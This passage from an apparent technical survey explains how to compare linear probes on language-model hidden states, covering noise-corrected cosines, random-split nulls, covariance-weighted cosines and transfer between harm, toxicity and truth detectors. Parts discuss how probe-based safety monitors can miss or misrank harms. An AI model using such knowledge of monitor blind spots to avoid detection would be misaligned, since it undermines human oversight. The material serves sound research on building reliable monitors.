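A cosine that differs from the random value is a weak finding, because almost anything two tasks share can produce it. At 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, yet only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Two sets of harmful requests could easily produce a cosine that large because both consist of short English commands. In the data from Scherbakov and colleagues, the direction from coldness to warmth has a median cosine of 0.163 with the 1,035 other concept directions. That is ten standard deviations above zero for a model with 4,096 dimensions, and most of those concepts have no special connection to warmth.

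A cosine that matches the random value may mean that the probes are mostly noise, or that they have found two meaningful directions that are nearly perpendicular. The second case is plausible because, as Guha (2026) explains in *Representational Capacity*, random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal, and many researchers think that models use this property to store more features than they have dimensions. Guha examined the token embeddings (the initial vectors for each token) of dozens of models and found that in many of them the cosines between tokens stay close to zero after training. Even related words such as "cat" and "dog" may have only modest cosines, which Guha suggests is because each leans separately towards a shared feature such as "animal". In another group of models, most of them with fewer dimensions, the average cosine between tokens was well above zero,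 typically between 0.1 and 0.9. These results are for embeddings, and their extension to hidden states is Guha's hypothesis, but they suggest that the expected cosine between unrelated learned vectors depends on the model and may be far from 1/√d.

### The same-task cosine

Two probes for different tasks are unlikely to have a higher cosine than two probes for the same task. To measure the same-task cosine, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on separate samples of one task's data and computes the cosine between the two weight vectors.

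The cosine between probes trained to detect the same thing in the same model can be low. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic responses from Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. Each probe was trained on 500 responses to a separate subset of toxic online comments. The layer, pooling method, standardisation and estimator (L2-regularised logistic regression) were the same for all ten. The average cosine between the weight vectors was 0.25 (an angle of about 76°), and individual pairs ranged from roughly 0.17 to 0.33. The probes still detected toxicity well, with AUROCs of around 0.96 to 0.97 even after Wehner and Fritz had fine-tuned the model on toxic comments in the ordinary way.

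Wehner and Fritz describe the probes as diverse and see this as an advantage, since different probes are less likely to fail on the same inputs. One of their explanations for the diversity, that training ends in different local minima, does not apply to logistic regression. The different samples are enough to explain the result. With probes this noisy, a cosine of 0.2 between a probe trained on toxicity and one trained on threats would be close to the highest value possible, so it would not show that the model represents the two separately.

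Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much more data is needed for a stable direction than for accurate classification. With only 8 stories for each side of a concept pair, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but the same-task cosine was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The cosine between halves of the full dataset, with 500 stories per side, was 0.994 to 0.995. These directions are mean differences from carefully matched stories, so probe weights trained on less uniform data will probably need more examples to become stable.

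Directions for different concepts also converge at different rates. Scherbakov and colleagues found that convergence is slower when the two sides of a concept pair use similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs in all three models. A same-task cosine measured for one kind of harm therefore cannot substitute for one measured for another. The earlier advice to match safe examples closely to harmful ones also has a drawback, because close matching is likely to make the weights less stable.

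The same-task cosine also depends on how the researcher splits the samples. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write their stories. Directions from 500 stories per side by one model and 500 by the other had a median cosine of only about 0.87, compared with more than 0.99 for random halves of the same size. A direction from one model's stories still classified the other's with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Splitting one dataset at random measures sampling noise but not the effect of the source. If harmful requests come from one benchmark and agent records from another, the fairest same-task cosine is between probes for the same harm trained on different benchmarks, where these exist.

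The same-task cosine is just as useful for judging a high value. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference have a cosine of 0.943. Scherbakov and colleagues can tell them apart because the same-task cosines are higher still. Without that comparison, the two directions would look like one concept measured twice.

### Correcting for noise

If we know how noisy two probes are, we can estimate the cosine they would have without noise. Write each weight vector as a true direction plus an error:

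a = α + ε_A and b = β + ε_B.

If the errors are independent and have no preferred direction, then in a high-dimensional space they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to α and β. The dot product a·b is therefore close to α·β, since the errors contribute almost nothing. They do, however, make both vectors longer. If N_A is the squared length of ε_A, then

‖a‖² ≈ ‖α‖² + N_A,

and likewise for b. Two probes for task A trained on separate samples have the same α but different errors, so their same-task cosine is

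ρ_A ≈ ‖α‖² / (‖α‖² + N_A).

In other words, ρ_A is the share of the weight vector's squared length that is signal. Substituting these lengths into the formula for the cosine between a and b gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Psychologists have long used the same reasoning to correct correlations between unreliable tests. If two probes have an observed cosine of 0.10 and both same-task cosines are 0.25, as for the toxicity probes, the estimated true cosine is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, and the angle falls from 84° to 66°. The correction widens the interval by the same factor, so an observed range of 0.04 to 0.16 becomes 0.16 to 0.64, not including uncertainty in ρ_A and ρ_B. The correction leaves an observed cosine of 0 unchanged and has little effect when ρ is high. Jiao and Anderson note that a near-zero cosine would be inconclusive if the directions were unstable. They found same-task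 cosines of up to 0.81 and 0.87 in their two models.

The values of ρ must refer to the sample size of the probes being compared. For mean differences, using k times as many examples divides the squared length of the error by k, so a same-task cosine of ρ becomes

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This formula closely fits the results from Scherbakov and colleagues. It correctly predicts their values of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories from their values of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8. It also correctly predicts their values of 0.994 to 0.995 for samples of 500 from those of 0.988 to 0.990 for samples of 250.

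The formula matters most when a researcher measures ρ by splitting a small dataset in half but trains the final probes on all of it. A cosine of 0.25 between halves corresponds to 0.40 at the full size, so the estimated true cosine in the example would be 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The formula also suggests that averaging the weight vectors of noisy probes would reduce the noise. If it held for the ten toxicity probes, their average would have a same-task cosine of about 0.77.

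Logistic regression strains these assumptions. Its errors are larger in directions where the data vary little, because training constrains the weights less there. If the errors are concentrated in a few dimensions, two error vectors can have a sizeable dot product by chance. The estimates are also biased, because the penalty and the limited sample pull the average weight vector away from the one that unlimited data would give. Comparing equally biased probes cannot reveal this bias. The correction therefore estimates the cosine between two average probes at that sample size and penalty, which may differ from the cosine between the best possible probes. The correction is safer for mean differences, which are unbiased.

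Shared examples are a more serious problem, because when two mean-difference directions use the same safe examples, any error in the safe mean enters both with the same sign. With equal class sizes and equal spread, this shared error makes up half of each direction's noise. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular and ρ is 0.25 for both, so noise makes up 75% of each vector's squared length. The shared error alone then produces an observed cosine of 0.375, which the correction turns into 0.375/0.25 = 1.5, an impossible value for a cosine. A corrected cosine well above 1 therefore suggests that the errors are not independent, but dependent errors can also produce a plausible value.

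The solution is to give each task its own safe examples, drawn at random from a common pool. If the pool is small, the researcher can instead split the data in half, take task A's direction from the first half and task B's from the second, then swap the halves and average the two cosines. Scherbakov and colleagues measured the cosines between neighbouring concepts across halves so that shared sampling noise could not make two concepts look more alike.

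### The random-split null

A cosine clearly below the same-task value doesn't establish that the kind of harm is responsible. The random-split null addresses this by dividing the harmful examples at random instead of by kind of harm, with everything else unchanged. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two kinds of dangerous instruction for household robots. In textual danger, the wording is alarming, as in "ignite the curtain". In physical danger, harmless words describe an action with dangerous consequences, such as microwaving an egg.

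Wang and colleagues trained two logistic regression probes on the last token's hidden state at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-3B, one to separate safe instructions from textually dangerous ones and the other to separate safe instructions from physically dangerous ones. They used 600 instructions from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that takes place in a simulated home, of which 300 were safe, 113 textually dangerous and 187 physically dangerous. The angle between the two probes' weight vectors was 76.33°, a cosine of 0.24.

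They then split the 300 dangerous instructions at random into groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each group against the same 300 safe instructions, and measured the angle between them. Over 200 repetitions, the angle averaged 60.35°, with a standard deviation of 1.58°. The observed angle was about ten standard deviations higher, and no random split reached it. Wang and colleagues report p < 0.0001. With 200 splits, counting can only show that p is below about 0.005, so they presumably got the smaller figure by treating the angles as normally distributed, but the result is clear either way.

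The size of the null angle matters as much as the test. Random groups contain the same mixture of dangers, so with unlimited data their probes would be identical. The 60° between them therefore comes from sampling noise, and its cosine, 0.49, is a kind of same-task cosine. Separating the examples by kind of danger adds only 16°, which lowers the cosine to 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 0.49 to correct for noise would suggest a true cosine of 0.48, but all the probes share their safe examples, so part of the 0.24 may be shared error and the true value could be much lower.

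Wang and colleagues say their goal is to show that physical danger is a separate target that needs its own treatment, not to show strict orthogonality. They completed the null test for one model and describe the similar angles in larger models as an observed pattern.

Rejecting this null shows that the division into textual and physical danger is better than arbitrary, but not that danger is what distinguishes the groups. Dividing the instructions by length or by room might also produce a larger angle than chance. This is a concern here because an instruction counted as textual danger if it contained any of 25 keywords. A classifier that used only word frequencies detected 94.7% of the textual examples, slightly more than the 93.8% detected by a probe trained on both kinds of danger. The textual direction may therefore largely reflect those keywords.

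A stricter null comes from dividing the harmful examples by something systematic but irrelevant. Tsatsos built controls of this type for a different question, whether further training rotates a model's direction for unsafe prompts more than other directions. He divided his eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in all 35 possible ways and computed a mean difference for each division. He added three more controls, one based on prompt length. In models trained on another model's output, the safety direction rotated by 31° to 35°, but the directions from the 35 group divisions rotated almost as much or slightly more. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. For the robot instructions, the equivalent would be to divide the dangerous examples by room, object or length and check whether those angles also reach 76°.

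### The effect of a shared safe class

Wang and colleagues also measured the angle between the two mean-difference directions, which gives a rather different picture.

| Model | Angle between mean differences (cosine) | Angle between probe weights (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.1° (0.65) | 75.9° (0.24) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6° (0.58) | 74.2° (0.27) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.2° (0.45) | 71.6° (0.32) |
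| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.7° (0.38) | 71.9° (0.31) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.9° (0.84) | 77.3° (0.22) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 58.9° (0.52) | 71.1° (0.32) |

In Phi-3.5-mini, the same examples at the same layer give an angle of 33° between mean differences and 77° between probe weights. As the Qwen models get larger, the angle between mean differences grows, while the angle between probe weights shrinks slightly. Judged by the mean differences, textual and physical danger have much in common in the smaller models. But both differences are measured from the same safe class, and this alone can produce a substantial cosine.

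Let s, t and p be the mean hidden states of the safe, textual and physical examples, and suppose that all three are the same distance L apart. The two directions are t − s and p − s, and the difference between them is t − p. Therefore

L² = ‖t − p‖² = ‖(t − s) − (p − s)‖² = L² + L² − 2(t − s)·(p − s),

so the dot product is L²/2. Dividing by the product of the lengths, L², gives a cosine of 0.5. The three means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at the safe corner is 60°.

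The two harms need not be similar for this to happen. If each class has one feature of its own, the means might be s = (1, 0, 0), t = (0, 1, 0) and p = (0, 0, 1). The directions are then (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), which overlap only because both point away from the safe class's feature. For household instructions, that feature could be something as ordinary as words about tidying. In the first section's toy example, the safe class was at the origin and had no such feature, so the two mean differences were perpendicular.

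For other triangles, where the harm classes are at distances A and B from the safe class and C from each other, the cosine is (A² + B² − C²)/(2AB). It is zero only if C² = A² + B², so the two harm classes must be further apart than either is from the safe class. If A and B are equal, the angles in the table imply that C is 0.57 times A in Phi-3.5-mini, 0.83 times A in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.11 times A in Qwen2.5-32B. The values for Qwen2.5-14B and SmolLM2 are close to those expected for three unrelated, equally distant classes.

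This 60° has a different cause from the 60° of the random-split null. The null angle comes from noise in probes that would agree perfectly with unlimited data, so it should shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows. The triangle's angle comes from the class means themselves, so it would stay at 60° however many examples the researcher collected. For the same reason, giving each task its own sample from a common safe pool removes the shared error discussed earlier but doesn't change the triangle's angle.

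A harmless third class can show how much the shared safe class raises the cosine. The researcher might take instructions about gardening, compute their mean difference from the same safe class and compare that direction with each harm direction. If textual danger has a cosine of 0.5 with both physical danger and gardening, the overlap between the two harm directions is weak evidence that they share anything specific to danger. Using a separate, well-matched safe class for each harm avoids this problem, but any difference between the safe classes then affects the cosine.

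The classification errors add some evidence on how much the two directions overlap. Wang and colleagues projected each of the 600 instructions onto both mean-difference directions in Qwen2.5-3B. A threshold on the textual direction alone misclassified 163 instructions, and one on the physical direction misclassified 159. A boundary using both directions misclassified 148, which is only 11 fewer than the better single direction, though Wang and colleagues take this as support for two separate signals. A probe on the full hidden state had an accuracy of 86.2%, or about 83 errors, which suggests that much of the useful information lies outside the plane of these two directions.

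A cosine is also symmetric, so it can't show whether one detector transfers better than the other. The detector based on textual danger caught only 19.8% of the physical examples, while the one based on physical danger caught 68.1% of the textual examples, even though the angle between their directions is the same in both cases.

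## Why accurate probes can look unrelated: the role of data covariance

In Phi-3.5-mini, the robot instructions from the previous section produced mean-difference directions 33° apart and probe weight vectors 77° apart. Sampling noise probably explains part of this gap, but the two kinds of vector would usually differ even with unlimited data. A mean difference describes how the average hidden state differs between labels. The weights that best predict the label also depend on how hidden states vary for other reasons, such as topic or length.

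The covariance matrix Σ summarises this variation. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. Σ alone can make two accurate probes perpendicular, even if the two harms change the model's hidden states in almost the same way.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. One channel records the signal of interest s plus a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the distractor:

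x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weight vector is (1, −1). It gives both channels equally large weights although x₂ contains no signal, so a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function might cut the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector of this kind a filter, and the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0). The same distinction applies to hidden states. If harmful content raises the first coordinate and text length raises both equally, a good probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, even though harmful content never affects the second.

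The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best weight vector is proportional to (1, 2). The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the best weighting raises this to 0.92. By the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, the AUROC rises from 0.98 to above 0.999.

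### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis makes the relation between the two vectors exact. Let δ be the mean difference for a task and let Σ now be the within-class covariance, which leaves out the difference between the class means. A probe with weights w separates the class means by w·δ, and its scores have variance wᵀΣw within each class. The best probe therefore maximises

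SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

To find it, we can change to coordinates in which the within-class noise has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. There the weights become u = Σ^(1/2)w, the mean difference becomes q = Σ^(−1/2)δ, and the ratio is u·q/‖u‖. This is largest when u points along q. Converting back gives

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

up to a positive factor. The largest possible SNR is D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the separation of the task.

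If Σ is the identity matrix, the weights and the mean difference point in the same direction. Correlations between coordinates can make their directions differ. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.8, and two tasks have perpendicular weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each vector by Σ gives mean differences of (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Their cosine is 1.6/1.64 = 0.98, an angle of 13°. Both harms raise both features, but each probe uses only one because the other mostly repeats the same noise.

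Conversely, orthogonal mean differences can produce nearly opposite weight vectors. If the mean differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), with a cosine of −0.98. Each probe subtracts the other task's feature to cancel noise.

Regularisation moves the weights between these extremes. A common way to regularise linear discriminant analysis is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. For the mean differences (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), the cosine between the weights is 0 without this constant, 0.34 with a constant of 0.1 and 0.87 with a constant of 1. As the constant grows, the weights approach the mean differences in direction, so the cosine approaches 0.98. Logistic regression behaves similarly, since a strong penalty also moves its weights towards the direction of the mean difference. A stronger penalty may therefore turn a low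 cosine between two weakly penalised probes into a high one, even if the data stay the same.

### Recovering the pattern from a probe

A researcher who has only a probe's weights and a sample of hidden states can still compute the pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a single probe it is proportional to

a = Σ_total w,

where Σ_total is the covariance over all examples from both classes. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate of the hidden state and the probe's score. For linear discriminant analysis, the result points exactly along the mean difference. For logistic regression with a penalty, the two can differ somewhat.

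Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Across 100 datasets, the correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for the weights of logistic regression without a penalty and 0.76 for those with an L2 penalty. After conversion to patterns, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every classifier.

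The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because each dataset had a different noise covariance. Covariance can affect the same-task cosine in the same way. Two benchmarks for the same harm may have similar mean differences but different covariances, because they contain different mixtures of topics and formats. Their probes would then have different weights even if both benchmarks were large and the model represented the harm identically in both.

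A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal present in many channels. This is a second reason not to read much into the small overlap between Azizian and colleagues' sparse truth probes.

Patterns are easier to interpret than weights, but they include everything that correlates with the score. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are shorter than the harmless ones, the pattern will partly reflect length. When two tasks share a safe class, their patterns can also have a cosine of 0.5 even if the harms are unrelated. Comparing the probes' outputs is a more direct way to answer a question about detection.

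### The covariance-weighted cosine

The covariance-weighted cosine of two weight vectors is

c = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

When Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, it gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary more.

It also has a simple meaning. Let s_A = w_A·x + b_A and s_B = w_B·x + b_B be the scores that the two probes give to the same hidden state x. The biases are constants, so they don't affect the covariance of the scores, which is

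Cov(s_A, s_B) = Σ_j Σ_k w_A,j Cov(x_j, x_k) w_B,k = w_AᵀΣw_B,

where the two summation signs with subscripts run over all pairs of coordinates. In the same way, the variances of the scores are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives c, so the covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. A researcher can compute it by running both probes on the same texts and correlating the results, without ever forming the covariance matrix.

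The weighted cosine doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the toy example from the first section, dividing the third coordinate by ten raised the plain cosine from 0.04 to 0.80 without changing any score. The weighted cosine stays at 0.04 because the change reduces the third coordinate's variance by the same factor that it increases the squared weights.

The plain cosine can understate or overstate how similar two probes' scores are. Suppose the three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100, 1 and 1. The weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a plain cosine of 1/26 = 0.04, so they look nearly orthogonal. But the first coordinate contributes 100 to the variance of each score, while the coordinate with a weight of 5 contributes only 25. The weighted cosine is therefore 100/125 = 0.80, and the two probes usually give high scores to the same texts.

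Two probes whose weight vectors are only 11° apart can produce uncorrelated scores. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a plain cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98 but a weighted cosine of (−100 + 100)/200 = 0. This happens because the small difference between the weights lies along the coordinate that varies most.

A similar problem arises when researchers compare text embeddings instead of probe weights. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence in two ways, by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra, a language model of the BERT family, the two vectors were almost orthogonal, yet they performed similarly on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. A nonlinear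 decoder trained to recognise sentence structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other. The information that two vectors share may lie in directions that contribute little to their length and therefore have little effect on the plain cosine.

### From the weighted cosine to transfer

The weighted cosine determines how well one probe works on another task if the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance. Suppose we apply probe A to task B, which has mean difference δ_B and within-class covariance Σ. Probe A's scores differ between B's classes by w_A·δ_B on average and have variance wᵀ_AΣw_A within each class. The formula from the first section, AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), therefore gives

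AUROC(A → B) = Φ(w_A·δ_B / √(2w_AᵀΣw_A)).

If probe B is the best linear probe for its task, then δ_B = Σw_B. Substituting this gives

w_A·δ_B = w_AᵀΣw_B = c √(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B).

The last square root equals √(δ_BᵀΣ⁻¹δ_B), which is D_B, the separation of task B. The rest cancels, leaving

AUROC(A → B) = Φ(c·D_B/√2).

If D_B is 3, probe B has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own task. A probe whose weighted cosine with probe B is 0.3 has an AUROC of Φ(0.64) = 0.74 on that task. The AUROC is 0.86 if the weighted cosine is 0.5 and 0.58 if it is 0.1.

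The next table applies the formula to the four pairs of probes above, with a separation of 3 for each task.

| Within-class covariance and weights | Cosine of weights | Cosine of mean differences | Weighted cosine | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8; (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Correlation 0.8; (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.98 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.04 |
| Variances 100, 1, 1; (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
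| Variances 100, 1; (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither of the plain cosines predicts the values in the last column. The second row is the most worrying for monitoring. The two harms change the hidden states in perpendicular directions, but each probe uses the other harm's feature to cancel noise. As a result, probe A almost always scores an example of harm B as safer than a harmless text.

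The formula also shows how transfer can be asymmetric even though the cosine is symmetric. If task A has a separation of 3, task B has a separation of 6 and the weighted cosine is 0.3, probe A has an AUROC of 0.90 on task B, but probe B has an AUROC of only 0.74 on task A. Differences between the tasks' covariances can add to the asymmetry, since the formula uses the covariance of the task being tested. The formula doesn't cover thresholds. A probe can rank another task's examples well and still miss most of the harmful ones, because its bias term comes from its own training data.

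### Measurements on truth probes

Ying and colleagues tested the weighted cosine in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes detected several kinds of false statements, and lies told to please a user or achieve a goal. For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained a probe on one, measured its AUROC on the other, and compared this with the cosine between the two datasets' probes.

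In a linear fit, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probes transferred. A probe trained on definitions, such as "a triangle has three sides", had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions, but the plain cosine did not distinguish the two cases. This bears on whether models represent truth in one way or many, which the next section discusses. In simulations with five data distributions, the weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.957, while the plain cosine had an R² of at most 0.553.

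They used the full covariance of the test data, which includes the difference between the class means, instead of the within-class covariance used in the derivation above. They described the strong linear relation as an observation and left a theoretical explanation to future work.

Ying and colleagues supplied one in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. If s is probe A's SNR on task B, AUROC is Φ(s/√2). With equally common classes and a very large separation D_B, the weighted cosine based on the full covariance approaches

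s / √(4 + s²).

Both expressions are S-shaped functions of s and flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. Its slope in the middle is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so a weighted cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67.

The measurement was also repeated on other models and subjects. The table shows R² for the weighted cosine, a version that uses each coordinate's variance but ignores correlations, and the plain cosine.

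| Model and task | Full covariance | Variances only | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of the author or subject | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The middle column matters in practice because a plain cosine between standardised weights, with the same standard deviations for both probes, is a weighted cosine that uses only variances. Standardising puts the weights in common units, as an earlier section recommended, but it doesn't make their cosine a good predictor of transfer, because most of the relevant information is in the correlations between coordinates, which this cosine ignores.

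The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because s/√(4 + s²) is also the ordinary correlation between probe A's scores and task B's labels. When probe B separates its training examples very widely, its scores correlate almost perfectly with those labels, so correlating the two probes' scores is nearly the same as correlating probe A's scores with the labels. The weighted cosine is then close to a second measurement of transfer, rather than a prediction from geometry alone. Ying and colleagues computed the cosine on one half of task B's data and AUROC on the other, so the result isn't circular. But they acknowledge that the method needs labelled data from the target task, and anyone with such data can measure transfer directly.

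Their estimates of D, which range from 22 to 2,725, also need care, since a separation of only 4.4 already gives an AUROC of 0.999. The estimates are probably this high because they computed D on the training examples, and a few thousand coordinates can separate a few hundred or thousand examples almost perfectly. An inflated D makes the within-class weighted cosine misleadingly small. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a weighted cosine of 0.3 if D is 3, but 0.03 if D is 30. A researcher who uses the Gaussian formula should estimate both quantities on held-out examples and treat the result as approximate, since a probe trained on limited data is not the best possible one.

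The fit also depends on the choice of vector and covariance. On the truth data for Llama-3.3-70B, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when Ying and colleagues used the within-class covariance. AUROC should still rise with the cosine in that case, but along an S-shaped curve that depends on the task's separation. R² fell to 0.79 when they represented task B by its mean difference, δ_B, instead of its probe weights, w_B. The derivation shows that transfer depends on δ_B, which equals Σw_B. Substituting δ_B for w_B applies Σ a second time and gives Σδ_B instead.

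### Dependence on the prompts

A plain cosine depends only on the weights, but a weighted cosine also depends on the texts used to estimate the covariance. For example, the weight vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a weighted cosine of 0.80 when the first coordinate has a variance of 100. If that coordinate tracks text length and the researcher selects prompts of nearly equal length, its variance might fall to 1, and the weighted cosine would fall to 0.04. Each value is correct for the texts used to compute it.

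The proportion of harmful examples matters when the covariance includes both classes. If a fraction π of task B's examples are positive, the result from Ying and colleagues implies that

full-covariance cosine = c √[(1 + π(1 − π)D_B²) / (1 + π(1 − π)c²D_B²)],

where c is the within-class version. For a c of 0.3 and a D_B of 3, this gives 0.49 when half the examples are harmful and 0.31 when 1% are. The transfer AUROC is 0.74 in both cases. Balanced benchmarks therefore give higher weighted cosines than real traffic, in which harmful requests are rare, so a paper should report the class proportions as well as the prompts.

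Two probes for the same labels have correlated scores on a balanced sample because both are accurate. The toxicity probes from the previous section had AUROCs of around 0.96. If two such probes made unrelated errors, their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.6 over both classes together. The within-class correlation would be zero, because it measures only whether the two probes' scores vary together among toxic texts or among harmless ones.

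It seems sensible to compute the within-class correlation between the scores of a harmful-request probe and a tool-use probe separately on each task's examples and on a sample of ordinary traffic. A high correlation on one task's examples and a low one on the other's would suggest that the probes both respond to something that varies mainly in the first dataset. The researcher would have to read the texts on which the probes agree to find out what it is.

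### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The vector that represents a feature in a model can differ from the best vector for reading that feature, even without noise, as in the "cat" and "happy" example from the first section. Garg and colleagues assume that only a few features are active at once. They write a_i for the vector that represents feature i and b_i for the probe that reads it. The probe works if b_i·a_i is close to 1 and b_i·a_j is close to 0 for every other feature j. Their Proposition 9 shows that a_i and b_i can be almost perpendicular even when the probe works.

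The construction starts from perpendicular vectors of length 1, with one vector c_i for each feature and two extra vectors, p and r. An example of it is

a_i = c_i + 3p and b_i = c_i + 3r.

The dot product b_i·a_i is 1, because c_i is the only part the two vectors share, and b_i·a_j is 0 for different features, so every probe reads its own feature perfectly. But each vector has a length of √10, so the cosine between a feature's representation and its probe is 0.1, an angle of 84°. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, as do any two probes. Garg and colleagues show that the starting vectors only need to be nearly perpendicular, which allows far more features than dimensions. In their bound, this arrangement requires up to 4⁴ = 256 times as many dimensions as using c_i as both representation and probe, so it may be an inefficient use of a model's dimensions.

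No hidden state has a component along r, so the 3r in every probe doesn't affect the scores, even though it makes up 90% of each probe's squared length. If the features vary independently, the probes' scores are uncorrelated. The covariance-weighted cosine correctly reflects this with a value of 0, although the plain cosine is 0.9.

Ordinary training would probably not find these particular probes, because a penalty on the length of the weights removes any component, such as r, along which the data never vary. But with 100 features, even the shortest vectors that read every feature exactly have plain cosines of −0.01 with one another, while the representation vectors still have cosines of 0.9. A researcher who compared these shortest probes might conclude that the model keeps the features in separate directions, when the representation vectors are only 26° apart.

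As the first section mentioned, such cases cannot arise when all the vectors have lengths close to 1, because b_i·a_i can then be close to 1 only if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Proposition 11 extends this to a maximum length γ for all representation and probe vectors. If every probe reads its feature to within an error ε, then

cos(a_i, b_i) ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²,

and the cosine between the vectors of two different features is at most

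εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

The second bound applies to representation vectors and to probes alike. With an error of 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| Maximum length γ | Lowest cosine between a feature's representation and its probe | Highest cosine between two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The guarantee weakens quickly, since allowing vectors 10% longer raises the highest possible cosine between two features from 0.15 to 0.59. It is also hard to check directly for a trained probe, because the lengths depend on the feature scaling and the penalty. It is simpler to compute the cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern. The earlier comparisons of logistic regression with mean differences suggest that this cosine is often 0.8 or more, well above the 0.1 in the construction. However, strong regularisation can also raise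 this cosine.

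## Testing for shared information: transfer, joint training and erasure

Two accurate probes with low cosine similarity may detect different information, or the same information through different weights. To help distinguish these cases, a researcher can apply one task's probe to another task (transfer), train a single probe on several tasks at once (joint training), or remove one task's direction from the hidden states and retrain (erasure). Researchers have used all three tests on truth probes, and they disagree about whether language models represent truth in one way or in many.

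### The transfer matrix

To test transfer between k tasks, the researcher trains one probe per task and computes the AUROC of every probe on held-out examples of every task. The results form a k × k matrix, with training tasks as rows and test tasks as columns. Each entry is best compared with the diagonal entry in the same column, which is the AUROC of the probe trained for that task.

The matrix should contain AUROC rather than accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a harmful-request probe is applied to agent records, and its scores average −4 for safe records and −1 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The AUROC is 0.98, but the default threshold of 0 catches only 16% of the unsafe records. The probe still ranks the records well, and only its bias is wrong. Lowering the threshold to −1.67, which 1% of safe records exceed, catches 75%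 of the unsafe ones. Setting this threshold requires only safe examples from the new task.

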